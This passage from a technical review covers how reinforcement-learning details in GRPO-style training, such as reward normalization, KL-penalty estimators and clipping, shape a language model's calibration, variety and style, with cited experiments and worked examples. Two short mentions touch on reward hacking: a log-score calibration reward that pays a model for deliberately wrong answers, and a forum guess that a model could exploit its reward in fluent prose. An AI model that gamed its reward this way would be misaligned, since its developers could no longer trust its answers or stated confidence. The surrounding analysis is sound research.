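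The distortion may not appear at the start of training. Bereket and Leskovec simulated the advantages for an event with a true probability of 0.7. When the forecasts were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, dividing by the spread of rewards caused almost no distortion, because that spread was about the same whether or not the event happened. When the forecasts clustered around 0.7, the division overstated the advantage of higher forecasts, and the error grew as the forecasts rose. A model can therefore learn roughly the right probability before it begins to exaggerate it.

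The local approximation isn't specific to the log-likelihood reward. The Brier score, another common proper scoring rule, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Its slopes differ from those of the log score, but they cancel in the same way. Bereket and Leskovec simulated advantages under a Brier reward and found a similar pattern, though they did not train a model with that reward.

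### A larger model and other scoring rules

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, did train with both rewards, on a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. The model searched an archive of news, read articles and then gave a probability for each possible outcome of a real event. The questions came from Polymarket, a betting site, and many had more than two outcomes. For each reward, the researchers trained one version with the division and one without, keeping the data and other settings the same.

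The Brier scores below add up the squared gaps over all the possible outcomes. They run from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Reward in training | Division by standard deviation | Brier score | Invalid forecasts, out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 13 |

Training with the division made the forecasts worse than those of the untrained model, which scored 0.731 on these questions. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771.

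Part of the difference under the Brier reward comes from invalid forecasts, which each score 2. Leaving them out narrows the gap from 0.090 to about 0.04. Under the log reward, invalid forecasts were rare in both versions, so the gap of 0.092 comes almost entirely from the probabilities. When Ye and colleagues compared only questions on which both versions gave valid forecasts, the version without the division still scored significantly better under both rewards. Accuracy did not differ significantly. The models trained with the division were more confident, and most of their loss came from probabilities that didn't match how often events happened. The significance tests account for variation between questions, but not between repeated training runs.

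With more than two outcomes, the division need not cause overconfidence. Ye and colleagues show that, in large groups and with the evidence held fixed, it makes the model aim at a distorted set of probabilities:

$$\tilde p_k\propto\frac{p_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

Here $p_k$ is the true probability of outcome $k$, $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the forecasts' scores when that outcome occurs, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the spreads are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the target becomes about 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13, which is overconfident. If the spreads are instead 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the target becomes about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which is flatter and makes the second outcome the most likely.

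For two outcomes, the same formula shows why each exaggeration leads to a larger one. If the forecasts cluster tightly, the odds at the distorted target equal the true odds multiplied by the odds of the model's current forecast. If the true probability is 0.7 and the model forecasts 0.7, the target is about 0.84. Once the model forecasts 0.84, the target is about 0.93.

The division also doesn't push toward an extreme in one case where the reward is a bonus for diversity. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies such a bonus, under which training should settle on a mixture of two answers. With groups of four, the division moves the predicted settling point from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained model with nine billion parameters ended at 0.695. The division still changed the mixture, but it made it more even.

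Other forecasting teams now leave the division out. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) left it out in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* because they wanted the scoring rule alone to determine the incentive. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on yes-or-no questions about news events with five proper scoring rules in turn, then tested it on 965 new questions. Of the two Beta rules among the five, Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on errors at probabilities near one half.

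| Reward | ECE | Average response length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.043 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 363 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained model) | 0.110 | 663 |

All five trained models were better calibrated than the untrained one, but the choice of rule clearly mattered, even though each rule rewards truthful forecasts. Response length varied sevenfold, although no rule scored it. The training code was the same throughout, so these differences come from the reward. The main comparison used one random seed per rule, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

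### Overconfidence when the reward scores only correctness

Most reasoning training rewards right answers without requiring the model to state probabilities, and models trained this way are often overconfident too. The division is unlikely to be the direct cause. With a 1-or-0 reward, it scales the push on every answer to a question by the same number, so it can't turn a push toward a cautious answer into a push toward a confident one. It could still affect confidence indirectly, by changing how much easy and hard questions count.

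*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured how a correctness reward changes a model's confidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked information. They rewarded one version only for correct answers. Another version also had to state its confidence, and its reward included a Brier score for that number. The researchers tested both on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

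| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA (%) | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets (%) | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The model was badly overconfident before reinforcement learning began. If almost all its calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was roughly its accuracy plus that error, or about 93 percent before training and 100 percent after training with the correctness reward. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by more than confidence did, so calibration improved. On the other datasets, accuracy barely changed, so the added confidence made calibration worse. The correctness reward explains a rise in confidence of about seven points at most, and most of the overconfidence came from the starting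 model.

Prompting the model trained on correctness alone to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier reward had an error of 0.09 even without that reasoning.

A second experiment supports this. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B became more confident, even in its wrong answers, after researchers trained it with GRPO and a correctness reward. One measure of its calibration error on AIME 2024 rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The experiment compares the model before and after training, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training code.

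Overconfidence matters in practice because some systems use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers need checking, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out. In those systems, a wrong answer stated with high confidence goes unchecked. The same paper argues that a correctness reward doesn't produce calibration and that developers have to train for it.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

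The reward that Damani and colleagues used combines correctness with the Brier score. For a stated confidence $c$ and a correctness mark $z$ of 1 or 0, it is

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

A model that is right with probability $p$ and states $p$ as its confidence earns $p^2$ on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. Adding a log score to the correctness mark is less safe, because it can reward the model for answering wrong on purpose. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50 percent chance of being right. Giving that answer with 50 percent confidence earns −0.19 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The log score works for forecasts because the model can't choose the outcome.

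The design of the reward can also make a model overconfident or underconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a range of rewards that favour one or the other, and the trained models tended to show the bias their reward favoured. The overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec found came from dividing by the spread of rewards, so an audit of the reward scores alone would miss it.

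Many calibration projects may still carry that risk. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes GRPO, including the division, as the typical way to train on rewards like the one above. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the risk is smaller than in forecasting, because the code divides the scores of both by the same number. But if a model gives the same answer every time, its responses are all right or all wrong and differ only in stated confidence, just as in forecasting a chance event. If the model gets 70 percent of many similar questions right, the division would push its confidence on them toward 100 percent.

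## How the penalty for drifting from the starting model is estimated

The KL penalty does more than any other part of GRPO's objective to keep a model's wording close to the reference model's. Training code can't compute the penalty exactly, so it uses an estimate based on sampled tokens. Some common estimates are correct on average but pull the model back toward the reference model with the wrong strength, or not at all.

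### What the penalty holds in place

A checker gives "102." and "Certainly! The answer is 102." the same mark. The KL penalty can treat them differently, because it applies to every token. At each point in a response, it measures how far the policy's probabilities for the next token have moved from the reference model's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

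The penalty is the reverse KL divergence. The forward KL divergence swaps the policy and the reference model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that the reverse form penalizes the policy for putting probability where the reference would not.

Suppose the reference model opens 1 percent of its answers with "Certainly" and the policy now does so half the time. Each "Certainly" adds the natural logarithm of 50, about 3.9, to the penalty before weighting. With the weight of 0.04 that DeepSeek used for its mathematical model, the penalty is equivalent to losing about 0.16 points of reward. With DeepSeek-R1's weight of 0.001, it is equivalent to losing about 0.004 points.

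Loosening the penalty can change a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. *Where to Look* (2026) describes a model that explores a scene to reach a target viewpoint and must decide when to stop. Before reinforcement learning, it succeeded 24.8 percent of the time. After GRPO, it succeeded 15.0 percent of the time with a KL weight of 0.05 and 9.4 percent with a weight of 0.01. A measure of how badly it judged when to stop rose from 2.4 percent to 10.9 percent with the higher weight and 23.5 percent with the lower one. The experiment varied the penalty's strength, not how the code estimated it.

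In *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant guesses that the penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to restrain a model's longer-term plans, so a model could still exploit its reward in well-written paragraphs. If this intuition is right, the effects of a faulty penalty should appear first in the model's style.

### Three estimates

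A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, so no program can add up the divergence over all of them. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* calls the exact calculation intractable for this reason. Training code instead estimates the divergence from the responses it has already sampled, by comparing the trained model's and the starting model's probabilities for each token.

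Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, described three formulas for doing this, now known as K1, K2 and K3. If $w$ is the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's, they are

$$K_1=-\log w\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2\qquad K_3=w-1-\log w$$

K1 comes directly from the definition, so its average is exactly right. But it is noisy, and it is negative whenever the reference gives the sampled token a higher probability than the policy does. K2 is never negative and is less noisy, but its average is slightly wrong. K3 adds $w-1$ to K1, which cancels much of the noise. The added term doesn't change the average because $w$ averages 1 over the policy's samples.

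Schulman tested the formulas on two bell curves with a true divergence of 0.005. K1's standard deviation was 20 times the true value, while K2's and K3's were 1.42 times. K2's average was off by 0.2 percent, but by 25 percent on curves farther apart, with a true divergence of 0.5. Schulman concluded that K3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator".

K3 isn't always less noisy for language models. Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to two possible tokens, while the reference assigns 0.5 to each.

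| Estimate | When the code samples the common token | When it samples the rare token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.68 | −3.91 | 0.64 |
| K2 | 0.23 | 7.65 | 0.31 |
| K3 | 0.19 | 45.09 | 0.64 |

K1 and K3 both average 0.64, the true divergence, but K3's standard deviation in this example is about ten times K1's. This is because the reference model still produces a token that the policy has almost stopped producing, and K3 is very large on the rare samples that contain it.

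### Why the right average can give the wrong gradient

Schulman's post was about measuring the divergence, but training also has to reduce it, which requires its gradient. The code usually either subtracts the estimate from each response's reward, treating it as a fixed number, or adds it to the loss and differentiates it. Early training on human preferences subtracted K1 from the reward, while GRPO added K3 to the loss.

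Each placement supplies only part of the gradient. The average of an estimate $k$ depends on the policy in two ways: the policy's probabilities appear in the formula for $k$, and they also determine which tokens the code samples. Its full gradient for a single choice of token is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k]}_{\text{estimate in the loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]}_{\text{estimate in the reward}}$$

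Automatic differentiation, the routine that computes gradients in training code, treats the sampled tokens as fixed. If the penalty estimate is only in the loss, the gradient leaves out how changes to the model's parameters affect which tokens are sampled.

Because the reference model is frozen, the gradient of K1 is just $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy. This is also why subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't bias the policy gradient. Putting K1 in the loss therefore doesn't pull the policy toward the reference on average, and increasing its weight only adds noise.

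Tang and Munos (2025) analyze the other formulas in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. K2 has the wrong average value but gives the correct gradient when used in the loss. K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence instead of the reverse. Its average gradient comes entirely from the added term $w-1$, which Schulman included only to reduce noise. Halving that term would halve the average gradient without changing the average value of the estimate. Tang and Munos call the resulting regularization "incidental" and regard the practice as a bug, which they trace to GRPO's pseudocode and to open-source projects including TRL.

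### The pull on one choice between two tokens

The table shows how much the formulas can differ in the two-token example. It gives the average gradient of the penalty with respect to the first token's logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive value makes the first token less likely and a negative value makes it more likely.

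| Estimate and placement | Policy (0.99, 0.01), reference (0.5, 0.5) | Policy (0.5, 0.5), reference (0.99, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| True reverse KL | 0.05 | −1.15 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.05 | −1.15 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K2 in the loss | 0.05 | −1.15 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.44 | −0.66 |

If $p$ and $q$ are the first token's probabilities under the policy and the reference, the true gradient is

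$$p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{p}{q}-\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

while K3 in the loss gives simply $p-q$.

In the first case, the policy has almost stopped using a token that the reference produces half the time, and K3 in the loss counters this change about ten times as strongly as the true penalty would. In the second case, the policy has started using a token that the reference almost never produces, and K3 in the loss counters this less than half as strongly as the true penalty would.

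In the first case, using K3 in the reward moves the policy in the wrong direction. The penalty is 45.09 for the rare token and 0.19 for the common one, so the policy learns to avoid the rare token even more, although the reference uses it often. With a weight of 0.05, the rare token's penalty is 2.25, more than twice the reward for a correct answer. The two K3 rows add up to the true gradient, apart from rounding, as the formula for the full gradient requires.

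These differences are very small when the policy is still close to the reference. For a policy of (0.55, 0.45) and a reference of (0.5, 0.5), the true gradient and the gradient from using K3 in the loss are both about 0.05.

Tang and Munos found the same contrast in language models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems and compared how much reward it gained for a given amount of drift from the reference. With a small penalty weight of 0.001, K3 in the loss did about as well as the correct gradient. K1 in the loss did worst, since it enforced no penalty. They then trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B one by minimizing the KL divergence between them. The two models began far apart, and K3 reduced the reverse KL divergence only slightly, while the correct gradient reduced it steadily.

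### From two tokens to verbal habits

If phrases behave like single tokens, using K3 in the loss should preserve a model's old habits more strongly than the intended penalty would, and restrict new ones less. This is an inference, and it may not hold for a habit such as hedging, which involves many tokens in many contexts, all dependent on shared parameters.

A calculation of where training would settle shows how large the effect could be. Tang and Munos give the best policy under each kind of penalty. With a reward $r(y)$ for answer $y$ and a penalty weight $\beta$, they are

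$$\pi_{\text{reverse}}(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\qquad\qquad\pi_{\text{forward}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model can open an answer in two ways, one of which earns 0.5 more reward on average, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Share of the better-paid opening in the reference model | Share after training, reverse KL | Share after training, forward KL |
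|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.3% | 91% |
| 1% | 60% | 80% |

If the reference model uses both openings equally, the less rewarded one still appears in 9 percent of answers under the forward penalty and 0.7 percent under the reverse penalty. If the more rewarded opening starts out rare, it becomes more common under the forward penalty than under the reverse one.

When two openings earn the same reward, both formulas keep their relative frequency the same as in the reference model. So at the end of training, the choice between these penalties should matter only for habits that something else makes more or less frequent. That influence could be the habit's link with correct answers, or a bias elsewhere in the code, such as dividing by length.

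### Four configurations compared in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems with K1 or K3, in the reward or in the loss, at penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used RLOO instead of GRPO, and responses were limited to 1,024 tokens.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
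|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every weight |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every weight except 0.1. Qwen's was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1. In the stable runs, accuracy was similar to that of runs with no penalty, as expected from the algebra. The researchers suspect that the zero-average term caused the instability by adding noise.

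Using the K1 estimate in the reward produced more accurate models than using the K3 estimate in the loss. The models were tested on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Qwen with a penalty weight of 0.05, scores with K1 in the reward were 6 percent higher on mathematics and 19 percent higher on science. For Llama, they were 16 percent higher on mathematics and 4 percent higher on science. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50 to 53 points would count as 6 percent.

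Shah and colleagues also tested Qwen at a weight of 0.1 with each estimate in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. All three configurations with a correct gradient, including K3 in both places, beat K3 in the loss alone. This is good evidence that the gradient matters, rather than some other property of K1.

The size of K1's advantage is harder to interpret because accuracy fell as the penalty weight rose, and two estimators with the same weight don't penalize drift equally strongly. In the two-token example, K3 in the loss resisted dropping an old option ten times as strongly as K1. Some of K1's lead may therefore come from a weaker effective penalty. Tang and Munos compared models at equal drift, with a much smaller weight, and found little difference.

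Shah and colleagues also tried asynchronous training, in which the responses come from an out-of-date copy of the policy. On the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, Qwen3-4B-Instruct became unstable when there was no penalty, when K1 was in the loss, and when K3 was in the reward. It stayed stable when K1 was in the reward and when K3 was in the loss, even though neither gradient is exactly correct when the samples are out of date.

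### Disagreement over where the penalty belongs

Shah and colleagues recommend K1 in the reward as the default, but with standard GRPO this can badly distort training. Suppose all four answers to a question are right, and the weighted penalties are 0.01, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.03. The scores become 0.99, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.97, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The policy would have learned nothing from this group without the penalty, but now it gets a full-strength push toward the answers with the smaller penalties. Making the penalty weight ten times smaller wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

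Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this point in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the objective, so subtracting the penalty before that division isn't equivalent to penalizing drift separately. They report that training collapsed when they put the penalty in the reward. *ARES* (2025) adds that this placement makes the advantages noisier. Shah and colleagues' stable results are compatible with these findings because they came from RLOO and Dr. GRPO, neither of which divides by the standard deviation.

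Putting the penalty in the loss has a different limitation. An early token affects which tokens come later, and therefore how far the rest of the response drifts from the reference. The correct gradient for a whole response includes those later costs:

$$\sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_s)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t)$$

Each probability here depends on the text before the token. A penalty in the loss normally includes only the term $s=t$, which is the penalty on the token itself. Yao and colleagues compute GRPO's advantage from the unpenalized reward, then subtract the sum of the penalties on later tokens from each token's advantage. For their larger model, this raised the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right.

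Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, reach the opposite conclusion about penalties on later tokens. They found that including them didn't help with reasoning, where responses are long and the reward is reliable, and they recommend penalizing each token separately, in the loss. They also recommend that this penalty have the correct gradient, which K3 doesn't have when it is used in the loss. Shah and colleagues didn't test such a penalty by itself, so their results don't contradict the recommendation.

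Zhang and Ba also replace the fixed reference model with a running average of the policy's recent parameters. On a set of olympiad problems, the two changes together raised a small model's accuracy from 50.8 to 53.9 percent. A moving reference no longer ties the model to its starting style, because a habit that grows slowly enough becomes part of the reference.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that K3's gradient can put unbounded weight on some tokens, and that the resulting noise degrades the quality of later samples. A large weight appears in the first case of the two-token example, where using K3 in the loss gives a gradient of about 0.005 for the common token and about 48.5 for the rare one. DeepSeek has corrected K3 in its own code by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Differentiating that product supplies the missing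 part of the gradient.

### Recipes without a penalty

Many developers avoid choosing an estimator by dropping the penalty, as DAPO and Dr. GRPO do. According to Shah and colleagues, the training library Prime-RL seems to have removed it entirely. *iGRPO* (2026), which presents a method in which a model improves on its own drafts, tested several weights and set the penalty to zero because the gains were marginal.

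Accuracy results often support removing the penalty. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, the version with no penalty did best. But accuracy tests don't measure changes in the model's style. If there is no penalty and the reward scores only correctness, nothing in the objective directly discourages changes in wording that leave the answer correct, so a developer who turns off the penalty to save memory may be removing the main restraint on style.

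### Whether the penalty favours one way of answering

Reinforcement learning often leaves a model with fewer ways of answering, a change known as mode collapse. Clipping can contribute to it, and researchers disagree about the KL penalty's role.

The traditional explanation for mode collapse is that the penalty uses reverse KL. Reverse KL adds little penalty where the policy has no probability, so a policy can settle on one good kind of answer and ignore the others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) says that this makes the standard methods for training reasoning models prone to collapse, and proposes an approximation to forward KL. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument. Its ideal target gives probability only to valid answers. Any policy that sometimes answers wrongly is infinitely far from that target in reverse KL, whatever the penalty weight, while forward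 KL stays finite and favors policies that cover all the valid answers.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the direction of the penalty matters less than its strength and the size of the rewards. Under the reverse penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. With a weight of 0.001, an answer that scores just 0.01 more than another has its relative odds multiplied by about 22,000. With a weight of 0.04, the factor is only 1.28. At the low weights common in reasoning training, the best policy therefore puts nearly all its probability on a single kind of answer even when rewards differ only slightly.

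*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that equal rewards don't bring variety either, because two equally rewarded answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If the reference is 100 times as likely to use one correct method as another, the ideal trained policy will be too, whatever the penalty's weight. The paper's remedy is to raise the reward of good answers that the reference is unlikely to give. With a weight of 0.1, adding 0.46 to the rarer method's reward would make the two equally likely. The remedy made language models' answers more varied without lowering their quality. Because it changes the scores, it is a change to the reward and not an implementation detail.

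Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of forward KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* use it as the distance to reduce between the policy and an ideal set of answers. GX-Chen and colleagues also study forward KL as a penalty for leaving the reference model, which is what K3 in the loss approximates, and find that it doesn't ensure variety. This fits the example of two openings, where the forward penalty kept the less rewarded opening in 9 percent of answers at a weight of 0.1. At 0.001, that opening would remain in about 0.1 percent of answers, which is far more than under the reverse penalty but still too few for most users to notice.

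*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that the model's variety kept falling without a KL penalty, while adding the penalty preserved some variety but made the model less accurate on the training problems. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximizing average reward, and lists KL constraints between successive policies among the remedies others have tried.

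*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every answer that the reference model does, and concludes that this prevents mode collapse. But that probability can be negligible. At a penalty weight of 0.001, if one answer scores one point lower than another, its relative odds are multiplied by $e^{-1000}$, so it would effectively never be sampled.

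### What researchers have measured

No known study has compared how K1, K2 and K3 affect the length of a model's answers, how often it hedges or how confident it says it is. This gap is the weakest part of the claim that the choice of estimator shapes a model's personality. The mathematics shows that the estimators differ in how they pull a model back toward its starting point, and experiments show effects on accuracy and stability, but any effect on conversational traits is still a guess.

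The nearest evidence is on variety, which Shah and colleagues measured as entropy in the Qwen models on mathematics and biology questions. Entropy stayed higher with K3 in the loss than with K1 in the reward, as expected if K3 does more to preserve the model's old options. The forward KL divergence also stayed lower with K3 in the loss, which fits the theory. However, Yao and colleagues found higher entropy with their correction for later divergence than with the usual penalties in the loss. Their method and K1 in the reward are both meant to penalize the reverse divergence of whole responses, so the two results conflict. The teams used different models and calculated advantages differently, and either difference could explain the conflict.

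Length would be a good trait to test next, because the formulas suggest that the two configurations affect it differently. When the penalty on each token includes later drift, a token that continues the response is penalised for all the drift still to come, while a stop token is penalised only for its own. K1 in the reward should therefore favour shorter answers, and K3 in the loss has no such effect. To test this, a developer could train several models with each configuration and compare the length of their answers at equal drift from the reference. Comparing them at equal penalty weights would not be enough, because one estimator might keep the model closer to the reference than the other at the same weight.

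## Limits on the size of each update, and the narrowing of style

PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit how far a token's probability can move on one batch. Clipping stops increases in probability sooner for rare wordings than for common ones, so it can make a model's answers more alike and strengthen its existing habits, even when the reward scores different wordings equally.

### How the clip treats rare and common tokens

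If $\rho$ is again the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when sampled, a token with an advantage of $\hat A$ contributes this much to the next update:

$$\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\hat A>0\text{ and }\rho>1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if }\hat A<0\text{ and }\rho<1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}\\[2pt] \rho\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

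Most programs set both limits, $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$, to 0.2. A token then stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by a fifth, if its advantage is positive, or fallen by a fifth, if its advantage is negative.

| Probability when sampled | Gradient stops at, upper limit 0.2 | Gradient stops at, upper limit 0.28 | Gradient stops at, lower limit 0.2 |
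|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.256 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | Never | 0.64 |

Suppose a model starts a certain sentence with "So" 80 percent of the time and with "Thus" 1 percent of the time. One batch can add 16 percentage points to "So" before the clip acts, but only 0.2 points to "Thus".

Both words' probabilities can grow by the same proportion, but the rare word, "Thus", reaches its limit when its logit rises by about 0.18, while "So" needs a rise of about 1.8. Consistent with this, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* that most tokens clipped during the first ten steps of a GRPO run had low probabilities. In *DAPO*, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

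How often the clip acts depends on the set-up. It acts only after the first update from a batch, and DAPO's recipe makes 16 updates per batch. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO training usually clips less than 1 percent of tokens. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports much higher rates in a run that learned from an older policy's responses. The clip removed 35 to 50 percent of tokens with probabilities below 0.4, and 5 to 15 percent of those above 0.8.

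### DAPO's higher upper limit

In the DAPO team's first runs with ordinary GRPO, entropy fell quickly, and the responses within some groups became nearly identical. The team attributed this to the upper limit, which kept unlikely tokens from becoming much more likely, and raised it from 0.2 to 0.28. They left the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

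For a token with probability 0.01, the change raises the stopping point only from 0.012 to 0.0128, but the difference compounds over many batches. If the token reached its stopping point in ten batches in a row, its probability would be about 0.06 with the old limit and 0.12 with the new one.

Entropy stayed higher with the new limit, and the sampled responses were more varied. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 36 to 38 percent, which is less than one extra problem on a 30-problem test, so the evidence is stronger for greater variety than for greater accuracy.

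Hao and colleagues varied both limits, and their results support the team's choice. Raising the upper limit slowed or reversed the fall in entropy, while raising the lower limit made the fall worse. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) objects that DAPO's version still discards all the gradient from tokens beyond the new limit, including tokens that might have led to useful new approaches. The paper's own method lets clipped tokens contribute to the update.

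### Why the two limits have opposite effects

Hao and colleagues explain the effect on entropy by dividing tokens into four kinds.

| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Making a common token more likely concentrates the policy's probability and lowers its entropy, while making a rare token more likely does the opposite. Negative advantages make tokens less likely, so they reverse these effects. Because the clip acts mostly on rare tokens, its upper limit mainly removes updates that would have raised entropy, and its lower limit mainly removes updates that would have lowered it.

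Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, isolate this effect mathematically by supposing that the rewards are random. Every token is then as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the four effects cancel, to a first approximation, and any remaining change comes from the clip. For a simplified update rule, the change in entropy at one point in the text is

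$$\Delta H\;\propto\;\underbrace{p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}}-H)}_{\text{lower limit}}\;-\;\underbrace{p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}}-H)}_{\text{upper limit}}$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ is the total probability of the tokens that have passed the lower limit, and $S_{\text{low}}$ is the average of $-\log\pi$ over those tokens. $p_{\text{high}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ are defined the same way for the upper limit. The entropy $H$ is the average of $-\log\pi$ over all tokens, so the signs depend on whether the clipped tokens are rarer than average. If a policy gives "So" 98 percent and two alternatives 1 percent each, $H$ is about 0.11, while $-\log\pi$ for either alternative is 4.6. Clipping the alternatives at the upper limit therefore lowers entropy, and clipping them at the lower limit raises it.

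The result depends on the policy giving one token a high probability at most positions in the text, as trained language models do. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 percent of positions before reinforcement learning and at 92 percent after 360 steps. When training started from a model with random parameters, whose token probabilities were nearly even, random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

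In Park and colleagues' experiments, when both limits are 0.2, the upper limit has the larger effect, so entropy falls. One likely reason is that the upper limit is closer in relative terms. A token reaches the upper limit when its probability is multiplied by 1.2, but reaches the lower limit only when it is divided by 1.25. DAPO raises the upper limit to a factor of 1.28, which makes the lower limit the closer one.

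Clipping doesn't necessarily change the final policy when the reward is informative. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* describes exact calculations in which the clip was active on 54 to 100 percent of samples early in training, yet every run settled at the same policy it reached without the clip. The paper leaves open what happens when the code reuses a finite batch and begins to fit its noise. Random rewards are entirely noise, so they don't pull training toward a stable policy, which could otherwise counteract a small but steady push from the clip.

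### Experiments on each limit

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on random rewards, with three seeds for each setting. A tighter upper limit lowered entropy and a tighter lower limit raised it, as the formula predicts. With the usual limits, random rewards also reduced entropy in Llama and OLMo models.

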